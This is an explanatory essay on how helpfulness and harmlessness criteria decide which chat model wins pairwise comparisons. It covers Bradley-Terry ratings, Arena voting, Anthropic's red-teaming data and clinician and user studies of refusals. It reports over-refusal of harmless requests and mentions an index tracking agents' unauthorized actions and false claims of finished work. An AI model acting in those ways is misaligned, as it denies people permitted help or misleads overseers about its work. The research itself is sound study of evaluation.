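# How the choice of helpfulness and safety criteria decides which language model wins a comparison

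## How chat models are compared, and what helpful and harmless mean

In a comparative evaluation of chat models, judges decide which of two or more models gives the better responses. Developers use the results to decide which version to release, and buyers use them to decide which model to pay for. The results depend on how the evaluators choose to define "better", and two definitions can produce opposite results for the same request. Suppose a user writes that a company website runs on an old version of some web server, and asks which security holes that version has and how someone would get in through them. One model lists the known flaws and explains how to exploit each. A second model replies that it can't help with breaking into systems and recommends installing the latest update. A judge who has to pick the response that does what the user asked will pick the first, while a judge who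 has to pick the response less likely to assist a break-in will pick the second.

Both judges have read the same two texts, and neither has made a mistake. The request reads the same whether the user runs the website or plans to attack it. The judges differ in their criterion, the standard each uses to decide which response is better.

### From single verdicts to a ranking

In a pairwise comparison, a judge decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Evaluators like this format because it is easy for the judge. A person who could not say whether a response deserves a 6 or a 7 can usually say which of two responses they prefer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose it for Chatbot Arena, the best-known public voting site for chat models, because they saw no easy way to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same grading scale.

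The simplest summary of many such judgements is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. It depends on how the evaluator counts ties. A model with 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 50% over all comparisons, 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes ties. The win rate also depends on the opponents, so 60% against strong models may be a better result than 80% against weak ones.

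The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, deals with the second problem by giving every model a strength $\xi$ and letting the difference between two strengths predict the result:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}}$$

Chess players know the same curve in other units, as the Elo rating. With ratings $R$ in place of strengths, it reads

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

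The conversion takes each model's strength, measured in powers of ten, multiplies it by 400 and adds 1,000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the multiplication and addition cosmetic because they don't change any prediction. For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, so the stronger model is predicted to win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of comparisons. The predicted share rises to 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

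Small gaps mean very little on this scale. Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in the software category of its text leaderboard on 22 November, with 1,549 points, and the next model had 1,548. A one-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.1%. For such close cases, Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each model's place, the range from the best to the worst rank that the statistical uncertainty allows.

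Fitting the strengths to the votes means finding the set with the smallest total penalty. For any trial set of strengths, the formula gives the outcome of each vote a probability $p$, and that vote adds $-\ln p$ to the total. If the formula gives the favourite a 64% chance, the penalty is 0.45 when the favourite wins and 1.02 when the underdog wins. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that pair, so that pairs shown often do not dominate the result. Their site used to report Elo scores, which chess federations update game by game, but switched to Bradley-Terry because it gives better estimates from a large number of votes.

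The method gives each model exactly one number, so if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A must beat C 76% of the time. The basic formula has no term for the kind of request or for what the voter cared about, such as helpfulness or safety, so a model that wins on recipes and loses on requests like the one about the web server gets a single strength somewhere in between.

The other property is that only differences between ratings matter. Adding 50 points to every model's rating changes no prediction, so the ratings can't show whether the whole field is good or bad. Zhang, Mai and colleagues raise this objection in *HELM Instruct*, an evaluation framework from Stanford. GPT-4's rating at the time, 1,162, placed it above weaker models but did not show whether it made things up in 1% of its responses or in 50%. Likewise, if every model on a leaderboard began to refuse the same reasonable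 requests, their ratings could all stay the same.

### Helpful, honest, harmless

The usual words for the competing criteria come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH). They chose the three words because they are simple and memorable, but warned that they are also "subtle and ambiguous". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a later paper on training methods, used the same three words as its working definition of an aligned assistant.

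Askell and colleagues define a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt to perform the task or answer the question, concisely and efficiently. It asks for details when it needs them and redirects requests that rest on a bad idea, such as building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, takes care with sensitive advice, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. They add that what counts as harmful varies between people, cultures and situations.

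Under their definition of helpfulness, the assistant should attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful". On a strict reading, instructions for a bomb are not helpful at all, and a refusal loses no points for helpfulness. Other researchers drop the condition. In *Prioritization First, Principles Second*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected definitions of helpfulness from seven sources and found that all seven differed. One, from work on balancing safety against helpfulness, is how well a response fulfils the request and provides the needed information. Under that definition, a detailed answer about the web server's flaws is the more helpful one whoever is asking, so helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness. A reported "helpfulness" score can rest on either definition, and the difference matters on prompts where fulfilling the request could be harmful.

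Askell and colleagues point out that helpfulness and harmlessness are the same criterion if being harmed is never in a person's interest and failing to serve a person's interest always harms them. They kept two criteria because in practice it is easier to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. They regard any clash between the two as superficial when only one user is involved, since a truth that hurts the user's feelings can still be in that user's interest. The clash is more than superficial when different people's interests conflict. If one person wants a bomb to use against others, no response serves everyone, and somebody has to decide whose interests the assistant puts first. Huang and colleagues give the example of computer security, where the same technical detail helps both an administrator who wants to close a hole and an intruder who wants to use it.

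Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict only when what the user wants could hurt someone, and most requests aren't like that. When someone asks how to get the smell out of gym shoes, a good answer endangers nobody, so two competent responses tie on harmlessness, and the more helpful one wins whether they are judged on helpfulness alone or on both criteria together. Often the two criteria favor the same response. Advice to soak the shoes in bleach mixed with an ammonia cleaner would be both harmful and unhelpful, because the mixture gives off toxic gas.

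Huang and colleagues propose to settle such conflicts with a "priority order", which ranks the three criteria separately for each kind of task. The evaluator compares performance on the top criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. In the web-server case, the refusal wins if harmlessness ranks first, and the list of flaws wins if helpfulness does. The proposal is useful because it makes the choice of order explicit, but someone still has to make that choice.

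### How Arena collects a vote

The largest public leaderboard, Arena, uses none of this vocabulary in its instructions to voters. A visitor types a prompt and reads responses from two models whose names the site hides. The instruction in Arena's *How It Works* is to decide which answer "best fits your needs" and then choose the preferred response. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated in September 2026, shortens this to a vote on "which response you prefer". Neither instruction mentions accuracy, safety or refusals. The omission looks deliberate, since Arena reassures its voters that "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!"

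The site shows the two models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. This keeps a voter's opinion of a company from affecting the result, unless the style of a response reveals the model. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

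Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the four buttons that voters had in the site's first years: the left response is better, the right one is better, a tie, or both are bad. They point out that the last button involves a different kind of judgement. A voter can pick the better response just by comparing the two, but calling both bad means judging that even the better one falls short of the voter's own minimum standard. A visitor who asks a harmless question and gets two refusals might well press it. But a Bradley-Terry score is based on differences between models, so no vote on a pair can lower both models relative to each other.

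Some Arena votes now come from users who did not choose to compare models. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from these chats have counted since 12 May. Users can skip the vote, and Arena fits its rankings using only the votes that pick a side.

The site has changed its name twice, and older papers use the older names. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024) and continued as a company called LMArena. It became Arena on 28 January 2026, according to the date on the Arena blog. Arena said the platform had "outgrown the 'LM'" and had more than 5 million users a month.

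The company also no longer measures only human preference. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a factuality ranking from July 2026, which covers part of what Askell and colleagues call honesty. An "Alignment Index" for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, followed in October. It tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a job, but not whether agents refuse harmful requests.

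### Refusals, automated judges and rubrics

A refusal is a response that declines the request. The model may write it, as in the web-server example, or a filter may return it before the model produces anything. The user sees a "no" in both cases. A partial answer falls between a flat "no" and full compliance. The second model's advice to install the update is a small partial answer, and a judge may or may not give credit for it.

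An over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. For example, a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux machine, and the model reacts to the word "kill" and replies that it can't assist with violence. Huang and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user asks for a post promoting militaristic aggression, the model refuses, and the user then asks for a post that encourages people to build a strong national defence. A judge who sees only the second request would call refusing it an over-refusal, but one who sees the whole conversation may suspect that the user wants the same post in politer words. Whether a request is judged harmless can depend on how much of the context the evaluator shows the judge.

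An automated judge is a language model or trained classifier that grades or compares other models' responses in place of a person. An evaluator might give one model both responses about the web server and ask it which is better, then repeat this for thousands of prompts at a cost that no panel of human readers could match. Arena has used automated judges since July 2026. Its AutoEval scores come from reward models, which are trained on past votes to predict what people will prefer. Arena offers these scores as a stopgap while a new model accumulates human votes.

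A rubric replaces the single question "which is better?" with separate criteria, each with its own scale. In HELM Instruct, a human or automated judge reads one response at a time and scores it from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues use the gym shoes example to explain why this is needed. One response recommends, in two sentences, washing the shoes with a mild detergent or using a deodorizer. Another is a long list of steps with headings, including baking soda and a night in the freezer. Readers who want detail prefer the long response and those who want a quick answer prefer the short one, but a vote for the better response doesn't show the reason for the preference. On a rubric, the long response scores high on completeness and low on conciseness.

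A rubric alone still doesn't determine which model wins. Suppose a judge gives the list of security flaws 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and gives the refusal 2 and 5. Both total 7, so one model wins only if someone decides to give one criterion more weight than the other.

### The choices behind a comparison

Anyone who compares two models makes several decisions, whether or not they write them down. They either tell the judges what criterion to use or leave it to each judge, as Arena does. They choose who judges, such as volunteers who bring their own questions, paid raters, security specialists, or another language model. They decide whether a refusal counts as a failure to answer, counts as the correct response to a dangerous request, or is tallied separately. They choose the prompts, and a test that never asks how to break into a web server can't show which model would explain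 it. Finally, they combine the results, perhaps by fitting one strength per model to all the votes, averaging scores with chosen weights, or ranking models on one criterion and using the others to break ties.

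## What raters are told to prefer

The most direct way to set a criterion is to write it into the raters' instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two sets of comparisons that Anthropic collected in 2022 under opposing instructions. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and they chose the one to continue with. For the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything a text conversation can handle and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the red-teaming task, which meant deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses, they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful response.

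Suppose a helpfulness worker and a red-teamer each send the question about the old web server. The helpfulness worker may well choose the list of security flaws because it answers the question, and that choice counts in favor of the model that wrote the list. The red-teamer will choose the same list because it is the more dangerous response, and that choice counts against the model.

### Anthropic's two tasks

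Anthropic's researchers say they did not want to define "helpful" and "harmless" themselves and mostly let the workers interpret the words as they saw fit. But in the longer instructions for the helpfulness task, they told workers to look for a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, like the help a friend or an expert would give. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. An invented price of $317 was "a terrible response". Admitting that the assistant can't search the internet was a good response, and adding a rough estimate to that admission was better.

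According to the same instructions, the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A worker who thought the web-server question came from someone who breaks into websites could therefore have chosen the refusal as the more *helpful* response. The helpfulness votes already partly measure harmlessness, and they fit Askell and colleagues' definition, which excludes harmful tasks, better than one based only on fulfilling the request.

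The red-teaming criterion was also broader than its name. In a later message to their regular workers, the researchers suggested treating factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful. A model could then lose votes for an error on both tasks, because raters could count it as harmful in red-teaming and as dishonest in the other task.

Raters also don't always apply the written instructions they are given. Anthropic's researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. On a sample of 320 comparisons, the researchers and the workers agreed on which response was better only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so the data largely reflected those people's idea of what "helpful" meant.

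Anthropic used the data to train some models for helpfulness alone and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers then compared the models, and Anthropic calculated a separate Elo rating for each criterion. The models trained on both criteria clearly won on harmlessness and were still very helpful. The helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful responses.

The conflict between the two instructions is clearer in Anthropic's preference models, which are trained on the workers' choices to predict which response a rater will prefer. A model trained only on helpfulness choices did significantly worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and one trained only on harmlessness choices did significantly worse than chance on the helpfulness data. Random guessing would be right half the time, so each model must have learned a pattern that predicts raters' choices on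 one task but tends to predict the opposite choice on the other.

The instructions are only part of the explanation, because the prompts differed too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Helpfulness workers brought ordinary questions and documents, while red-teamers asked for things like plans for a bank robbery. Preferring the response that best fulfils the request is usually right for an ordinary question, but wrong for a request like the bank robbery, where that response is usually also the most harmful.

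Training on a mixture of the two datasets largely solved the problem. Anthropic's researchers varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. They found that larger preference models were less sensitive to the proportions. They suggest that larger models are better at judging whether a request is reasonable and then applying the right standard. Judges comparing models face the same task, since one verdict has to cover both reasonable and unreasonable requests.

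Because red-teamers were asked to choose the worse response, a model could score very well on harmful requests by replying "I can't answer that", which is easy to learn and hard to improve on. Many models from an earlier stage of the project recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". But each red-teaming conversation continued from the worse response, so after the first turn the data contained little guidance on what a good response looks like.

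The researchers recommend that future experiments ask workers to choose the better response instead, with clearer instructions. They had asked for the less harmful response in early versions of the experiment, but some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful responses while voting for harmless ones, which led to errors in the data.

### One label or two

A developer can also ask raters for a single overall choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on labelers' comparisons of responses to prompts its users had submitted. The aim was to follow the user's intention, which included carrying out the instruction, staying truthful and avoiding harm. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT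 model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

InstructGPT's overall preference rate doesn't show how much of its lead came from following instructions and how much from avoiding harm. Most of it probably came from following instructions, since Anthropic's researchers describe InstructGPT as not having been trained for harmlessness.

*PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected two kinds of judgement. For a "single preference", an annotator weighs helpfulness and harmlessness together and picks one response. For a "dual preference", the annotator picks the more helpful response and, separately, the safer one. The dataset contains 166,800 comparisons of responses from three small models built on Meta's Llama family, mostly to prompts written to elicit harm.

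In the example that explains the labels, a user asks how to get the most effective poisons. Response A begins "Sure, you can", and response B apologizes and refuses. The dual labels mark A as better and B as safer, but the single label marks B as better. Anyone who sees only the single label can't tell whether B was the more helpful response or the annotator put safety first.

The dual labels come from Safe RLHF, a training method that uses one model to score helpfulness and a second, the cost model, to score harm. The cost model learns from pairwise choices and from annotators' labels of each response as safe or unsafe. The safety labels are needed because the safer of two responses can still be unsafe, as when both give instructions for poisoning someone. A cost of zero is meant to be the border between safe and unsafe, a fixed point that a Bradley-Terry score lacks. When Ji and colleagues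 compared the costs with people's safety grades, the zero point fell between grade 3, the highest grade they counted as unsafe, and grade 4.

Ji and colleagues then trained three models, Alpaca1 to Alpaca3, on each kind of label and compared each trained model with its starting version. The trained versions won the following shares of comparisons.

| Model | Helpfulness, single label | Helpfulness, dual labels | Harmlessness, single label | Harmlessness, dual labels |
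|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Dual labels gave the higher win rate in every case, although the harmlessness gain for Alpaca1 was tiny. Some of the improvement may come from the training method rather than the labels, because the single labels went into ordinary training with one reward, while the dual labels went into Safe RLHF, which has a separate cost model.

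### Five scores for one response

HELM Instruct, the Stanford framework with five separate 1-to-5 scales, is a cleaner test of whether the criterion alone can change the winner. Zhang and colleagues used it in early 2024 to compare GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and a model from Cohere. The evaluators were two groups of crowdworkers and two automated judges, and each rated the same responses to the same prompts on every criterion.

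The winner changed with the criterion. GPT-4 was strongest on helpfulness and completeness, while Claude v1.3 had the highest average scores for harmlessness and understandability. GPT-4 came first in 10 of the 20 combinations of five criteria and four evaluators, more than any other model, so Zhang and colleagues call it the best overall. Someone who cared mainly about harmlessness would have picked Claude.

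Claude often won on understandability and harmlessness by a narrow margin. Many models were already close to a perfect score on understandability, which left little room for a bigger lead. The margin on harmlessness may have been narrow because of the prompts. Two of the seven prompt sets came from Anthropic's work on helpfulness and harmlessness, but the rest were largely general requests, on which competent models rarely do anything harmful. The evaluators also disagreed quite a lot about individual responses. Across all criteria, the correlation between any two evaluators' scores was between 0.48 and 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a small lead on harmlessness is weak evidence that one model is safer.

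### What doctors preferred and how they scored it

The most detailed recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate language models. The clinicians saw two responses to a medical prompt without knowing which models had written them, and chose the better one. They also scored responses from −2 to +2 on separate criteria. The study covers 26,804 choices between responses from 13 models, made by more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries.

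The prompts on MOOVE included patient histories, questions about treatment and images to interpret, and none were meant to make a model misbehave. A response counted as harmless if it avoided dangerous recommendations. A score of −1 means a response could mislead or leaves out something important, and −2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. Elhassan and colleagues count both as failures. The table below gives their results for seven of the models, most of which date from 2025 or earlier.

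| Place by preference | Model | Bradley-Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

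GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the clinicians' favorite and had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of the 12 models with published scores. Llama 3.3 70B was second to last in preference, with a failure rate of 6.8%. If the preference scores are on the natural-logarithm scale of the basic Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 1.35 means clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Llama about 79% of the time.

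Clinicians liked the top two models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost equally, and the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap. A hospital that chose by preference alone would have had almost no reason to pick one over the other. But GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Preference rank was almost unrelated to harmlessness failures across the 12 models, with a rank correlation of about 0.06. DeepSeek-Chat ranked third in preference and had the lowest harmlessness failure rate, while GPT-4o ranked last and failed often. In the text, Elhassan and colleagues report a much stronger correlation of −0.64 and write that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. The published scores don't support either statement. Every model's average for harmlessness was positive, and the only negative average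 for accuracy belonged to the model ranked ninth. The scores don't show that clinicians tend to favor the more dangerous models.

As Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge, the models did not all answer the same questions, which is a large caveat to all these failure rates. Each specialty chose models relevant to its own work, and only models that can process images received electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Electrocardiograms were extremely difficult for the models. Clinicians found a failure of accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of the responses about them, compared with 3.6% of those about reproductive health. GPT-4o had to interpret electrocardiograms and Llama 3.3 did not, so part of the difference between their failure rates reflects the questions they were given. Llama's perfect record on accuracy may also rest on few ratings, since the uncertainty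 range for its average score extends to 2.32 on a scale that ends at 2.

### How often a vote contradicts a safety score

A better test compares each vote with the scores that the same clinician gave to the same two responses. Because both models answered the same prompt, differences in difficulty cancel out. Elhassan and colleagues could do this for 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. They calculated how often the chosen response scored strictly lower than the rejected one, and how often it scored lower or the same.

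| Criterion | Chosen response scored lower | Chosen response scored lower or the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize the second column. In 46.0% of votes, the winning response had no advantage in harmlessness, and in 19.8% it had no advantage on any of the criteria the clinician had scored. Either something else decided those votes, or the scale was too coarse to register the difference.

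But most of the 46.0% are ties. In 42.0% of all votes, both responses got the same harmlessness score, and in 4.0% the clinician chose the response with the lower score. In the remaining 54.0%, the clinician chose the response with the higher score. So when clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the response they rated safer 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). The same calculation gives 97% for accuracy.

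These are high figures for a study that calls preference a poor proxy for safety. They may be somewhat too high, because someone who has just decided that a response is better may also score it more generously. Even so, clinicians rarely voted against their own safety scores, which makes it hard to argue that they knowingly trade safety for a pleasant style.

The individual votes follow safety closely, but the ranking hardly does. One reason is that the failure rates come from different cases, so a model with difficult cases can fail often and still beat its opponents on those cases. Another is that a vote records only which response was better. Suppose two models both misread an electrocardiogram in a way that could kill the patient, and one explains its reading more clearly. The clinician gives both −2 for harmlessness and votes for the clearer one. The vote doesn't contradict the harmlessness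 scores, yet the winner's Bradley-Terry score and failure rate both go up.

Clinicians agreed moderately with each other on harmlessness scores and less on accuracy scores, so a different group might have scored some of the failures differently.

### What predicted the votes

To see what drove the votes, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict each one from differences between the two responses. They used three groups of features. The safety group contained the clinicians' scores for accuracy and harmlessness, and the behavior group recorded whether a response refused or escalated the case. The group they call "surface" contained length together with the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness. They measured how well each group predicted the votes with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

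$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the votes, which is the $-\ln p$ penalty used to fit the Bradley-Terry strengths, summed over all votes and with its sign reversed. The baseline $\ell_0$ is the same sum for a prediction that uses no features, which in this case is a coin toss. The result is 0 for a prediction no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one.

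The $R^2$ values are easier to understand as probabilities. A coin toss gives each choice a probability of 50%, which means a penalty $-\ln p$ of 0.693 per vote. The safety group had an $R^2$ of 0.551, so the average penalty falls to 0.693 × (1 − 0.551), or 0.311, the same as if every actual choice had been given a probability of 73%.

| Features used | $R^2$ | Equivalent probability of the actual choice |
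|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues convert the values for the three groups into shares, 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface features, and conclude that surface features outweigh safety. The difference is small, and the shares don't show how much the two groups overlap. If the groups measured separate things, their values would add up to about the combined 0.731, but they add up to 1.139. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises $R^2$ by 0.18, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.14. Much of what predicts the votes is common to both groups, probably because a good medical answer tends to be accurate, clear and complete at once.

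"Surface" is also a questionable name for this group, because it includes completeness as well as length. A response that omits a dangerous drug interaction is incomplete, and doctors wouldn't consider that a matter of presentation. Length can be padding, and winning responses did tend to be longer than losing ones. An analysis with only length in the surface group would be a better test of whether style sways clinicians.

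The surface features had a share of 66.4% in urology but 54.1% in internal medicine. Clinicians in different fields may therefore judge "the better response" by different criteria, although the questions also differed between fields.

Models refused in at most about 5% of responses in every breakdown of the data, and a feature that rare can't explain many votes. The near-zero value for refusal and escalation therefore doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to refusals.

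### Letting safety scores overrule votes

As a correction, Elhassan and colleagues also propose counting a vote for response B when a clinician preferred response A but scored B higher for harmlessness or accuracy. After flipping all such votes, they refit the Bradley-Terry scores. Several more conservative models then move up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones move down. The researchers warn against reading the new order as a definitive safety ranking, because the models still answered different questions.

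The correction resembles the priority order that Huang and colleagues propose. The safety scores come first, and the clinician's preference counts only if it doesn't conflict with them. This rule is stricter than a weighted average, in which a large enough advantage in helpfulness could make up for a lower safety score.

The rule can't change very much, though, because it flips at most about 6% of votes in the 5,168 comparisons with complete data. The chosen response scored lower on harmlessness in 4.0% of those votes and lower on accuracy in 2.1%. If A beats B by 58 votes to 42 and the rule flips six of A's wins, A still leads by 52 to 48. If the original result were 55 to 45, the same six flips would put B ahead by 51 to 49. The rule therefore mostly reorders models that were already close, unless the flips are concentrated on a few models.

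The rule also ignores how far apart the scores are. It flips a vote whether the rejected and chosen responses scored +2 and +1, which are both good, or +1 and −2. When the scores tie, it leaves the vote unchanged, so the model that explained its fatal misreading more clearly still wins.

The oddest result is that when the two safety criteria disagree, the vote goes to the response the clinician did not choose. Suppose A is more accurate and B is more harmless. If the clinician chose A, B gets the vote for being more harmless, and if the clinician chose B, A gets it for being more accurate. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to decide whether accuracy or harmlessness comes first.

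## What users vote for when no criterion is given

Arena shows visitors two responses to their question and asks them to vote for the one that best fits their needs. A visitor who asks about the security holes in an old web server probably wants an answer, and the server's owner, whom the answer could harm, doesn't vote. Anthropic's crowdworkers and the clinicians on MOOVE had instructions or scales that mentioned harm, but Arena's voters choose their own standards, and researchers have to infer those from the winning responses.

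### How refusals do in Arena votes

The clearest pattern is that voters dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses 49,938 of 57,477 Arena comparisons, those in which the user sent a single prompt. It excludes longer conversations because their votes might reflect later exchanges, such as the user's attempts to talk a model out of a refusal.

To find the refusals, Pasch first searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", which turned up about 6,700 comparisons. He labeled both responses in 1,750 of them by hand and used the labels to train a classifier, which sorted all nearly 100,000 responses into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines for reasons of safety, law or propriety, as when a user asks how to hack a computer. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or the ability, for example to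 look up today's gold price. In an ethical or technical disclaimer, the model mentions the same kind of problem but attempts the task anyway. Everything else counts as an ordinary answer.

Under Pasch's rules, a response that declines the request but offers a safe alternative still counts as a refusal, so the advice to update the web server would not have changed the label. The classifier correctly labeled 88% of the responses that Pasch held back from training. Its errors probably make the penalty for refusing look smaller than it is, because ordinary answers that it mislabels as refusals win as often as other ordinary answers.

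The table shows how each type did. The last column, calculated from Pasch's win and loss rates, leaves out ties.

| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
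| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Ethical refusals had the most ties, probably because the other model often refused too. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons and technical refusals won 13%.

Ethical refusals do worse than technical ones, although neither gives users what they asked for. Pasch suggests that people take an ethical refusal as a judgement on their motives, whereas a technical refusal just describes a limit of the system. That's plausible, but the votes can't confirm it, because the two kinds of refusal also respond to different prompts. When one model responds that it can't look up the gold price, for example, the other may have no better answer than an invented price.

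Users penalize warnings much less than refusals. Answers with ethical disclaimers won 27% of comparisons against ordinary answers, and those with technical disclaimers won 25%. A model that lists the web server's flaws after a sentence about getting the owner's permission would probably keep most of its wins.

Refusals might also lose because they are short, or because the models that refuse most are weak in other ways. Pasch therefore ran a regression that controls for which models were competing, the length of both responses and their similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. The first figure can't be literally true, since ordinary answers win only 36% of the time. Linear regression can produce such a figure because it doesn't keep predicted probabilities above zero. The regression is good evidence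 that length and model quality don't fully account for the penalty, but the raw win rates are a better guide to its size.

Voters penalize each refusal heavily, but refusals are rare, so the effect on a model's overall rating is modest. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one refuses 3% of prompts on ethical grounds, about the average in Pasch's data, and wins 14% of the decisive votes on those prompts instead of 50%. Its overall win rate drops to 48.9%, which lowers its rating by 7 or 8 Elo points. If it refuses 10% of prompts, it loses about 25 points. If each tie counts as half a win, the losses are about 5 and 15 points. Losing even a few points can change a model's rank at the top of a leaderboard where one point can separate first from second, but it won't make a strong model look weak.

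### Whether the prompt deserved a refusal

The penalty would matter less for safety if voters mostly punished refusals of harmless requests. Pasch ran the prompts behind the 2,655 ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged 796 of them for subjects like violence, hate and illegal acts. The remaining 70% included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so many of those were probably refusals of harmless requests.

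Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Voters seem a little more forgiving when the prompt was flagged, but even then a refusal loses about four times as often as it wins. The difference may overstate their tolerance, because the other model is also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer. Pasch also breaks the results down by type of harm, but those figures look unreliable because the published rates for sexual and violent prompts are identical, although one set is based on 42 refusals and the other on 234.

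The wording of a refusal makes some difference to how users vote. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and an increase of one standard deviation in similarity to the prompt with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Voters may therefore give some credit to a model that explains its objection and engages with the user, like the "hostage negotiator" that Anthropic's researchers wanted. But length is a crude measure of explanation, and it had no significant effect for technical refusals.

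### What else the votes reward

Pasch set out to study refusals, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found the relevant features without listing them in advance. They turned each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four out of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on examples. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with response length held constant.

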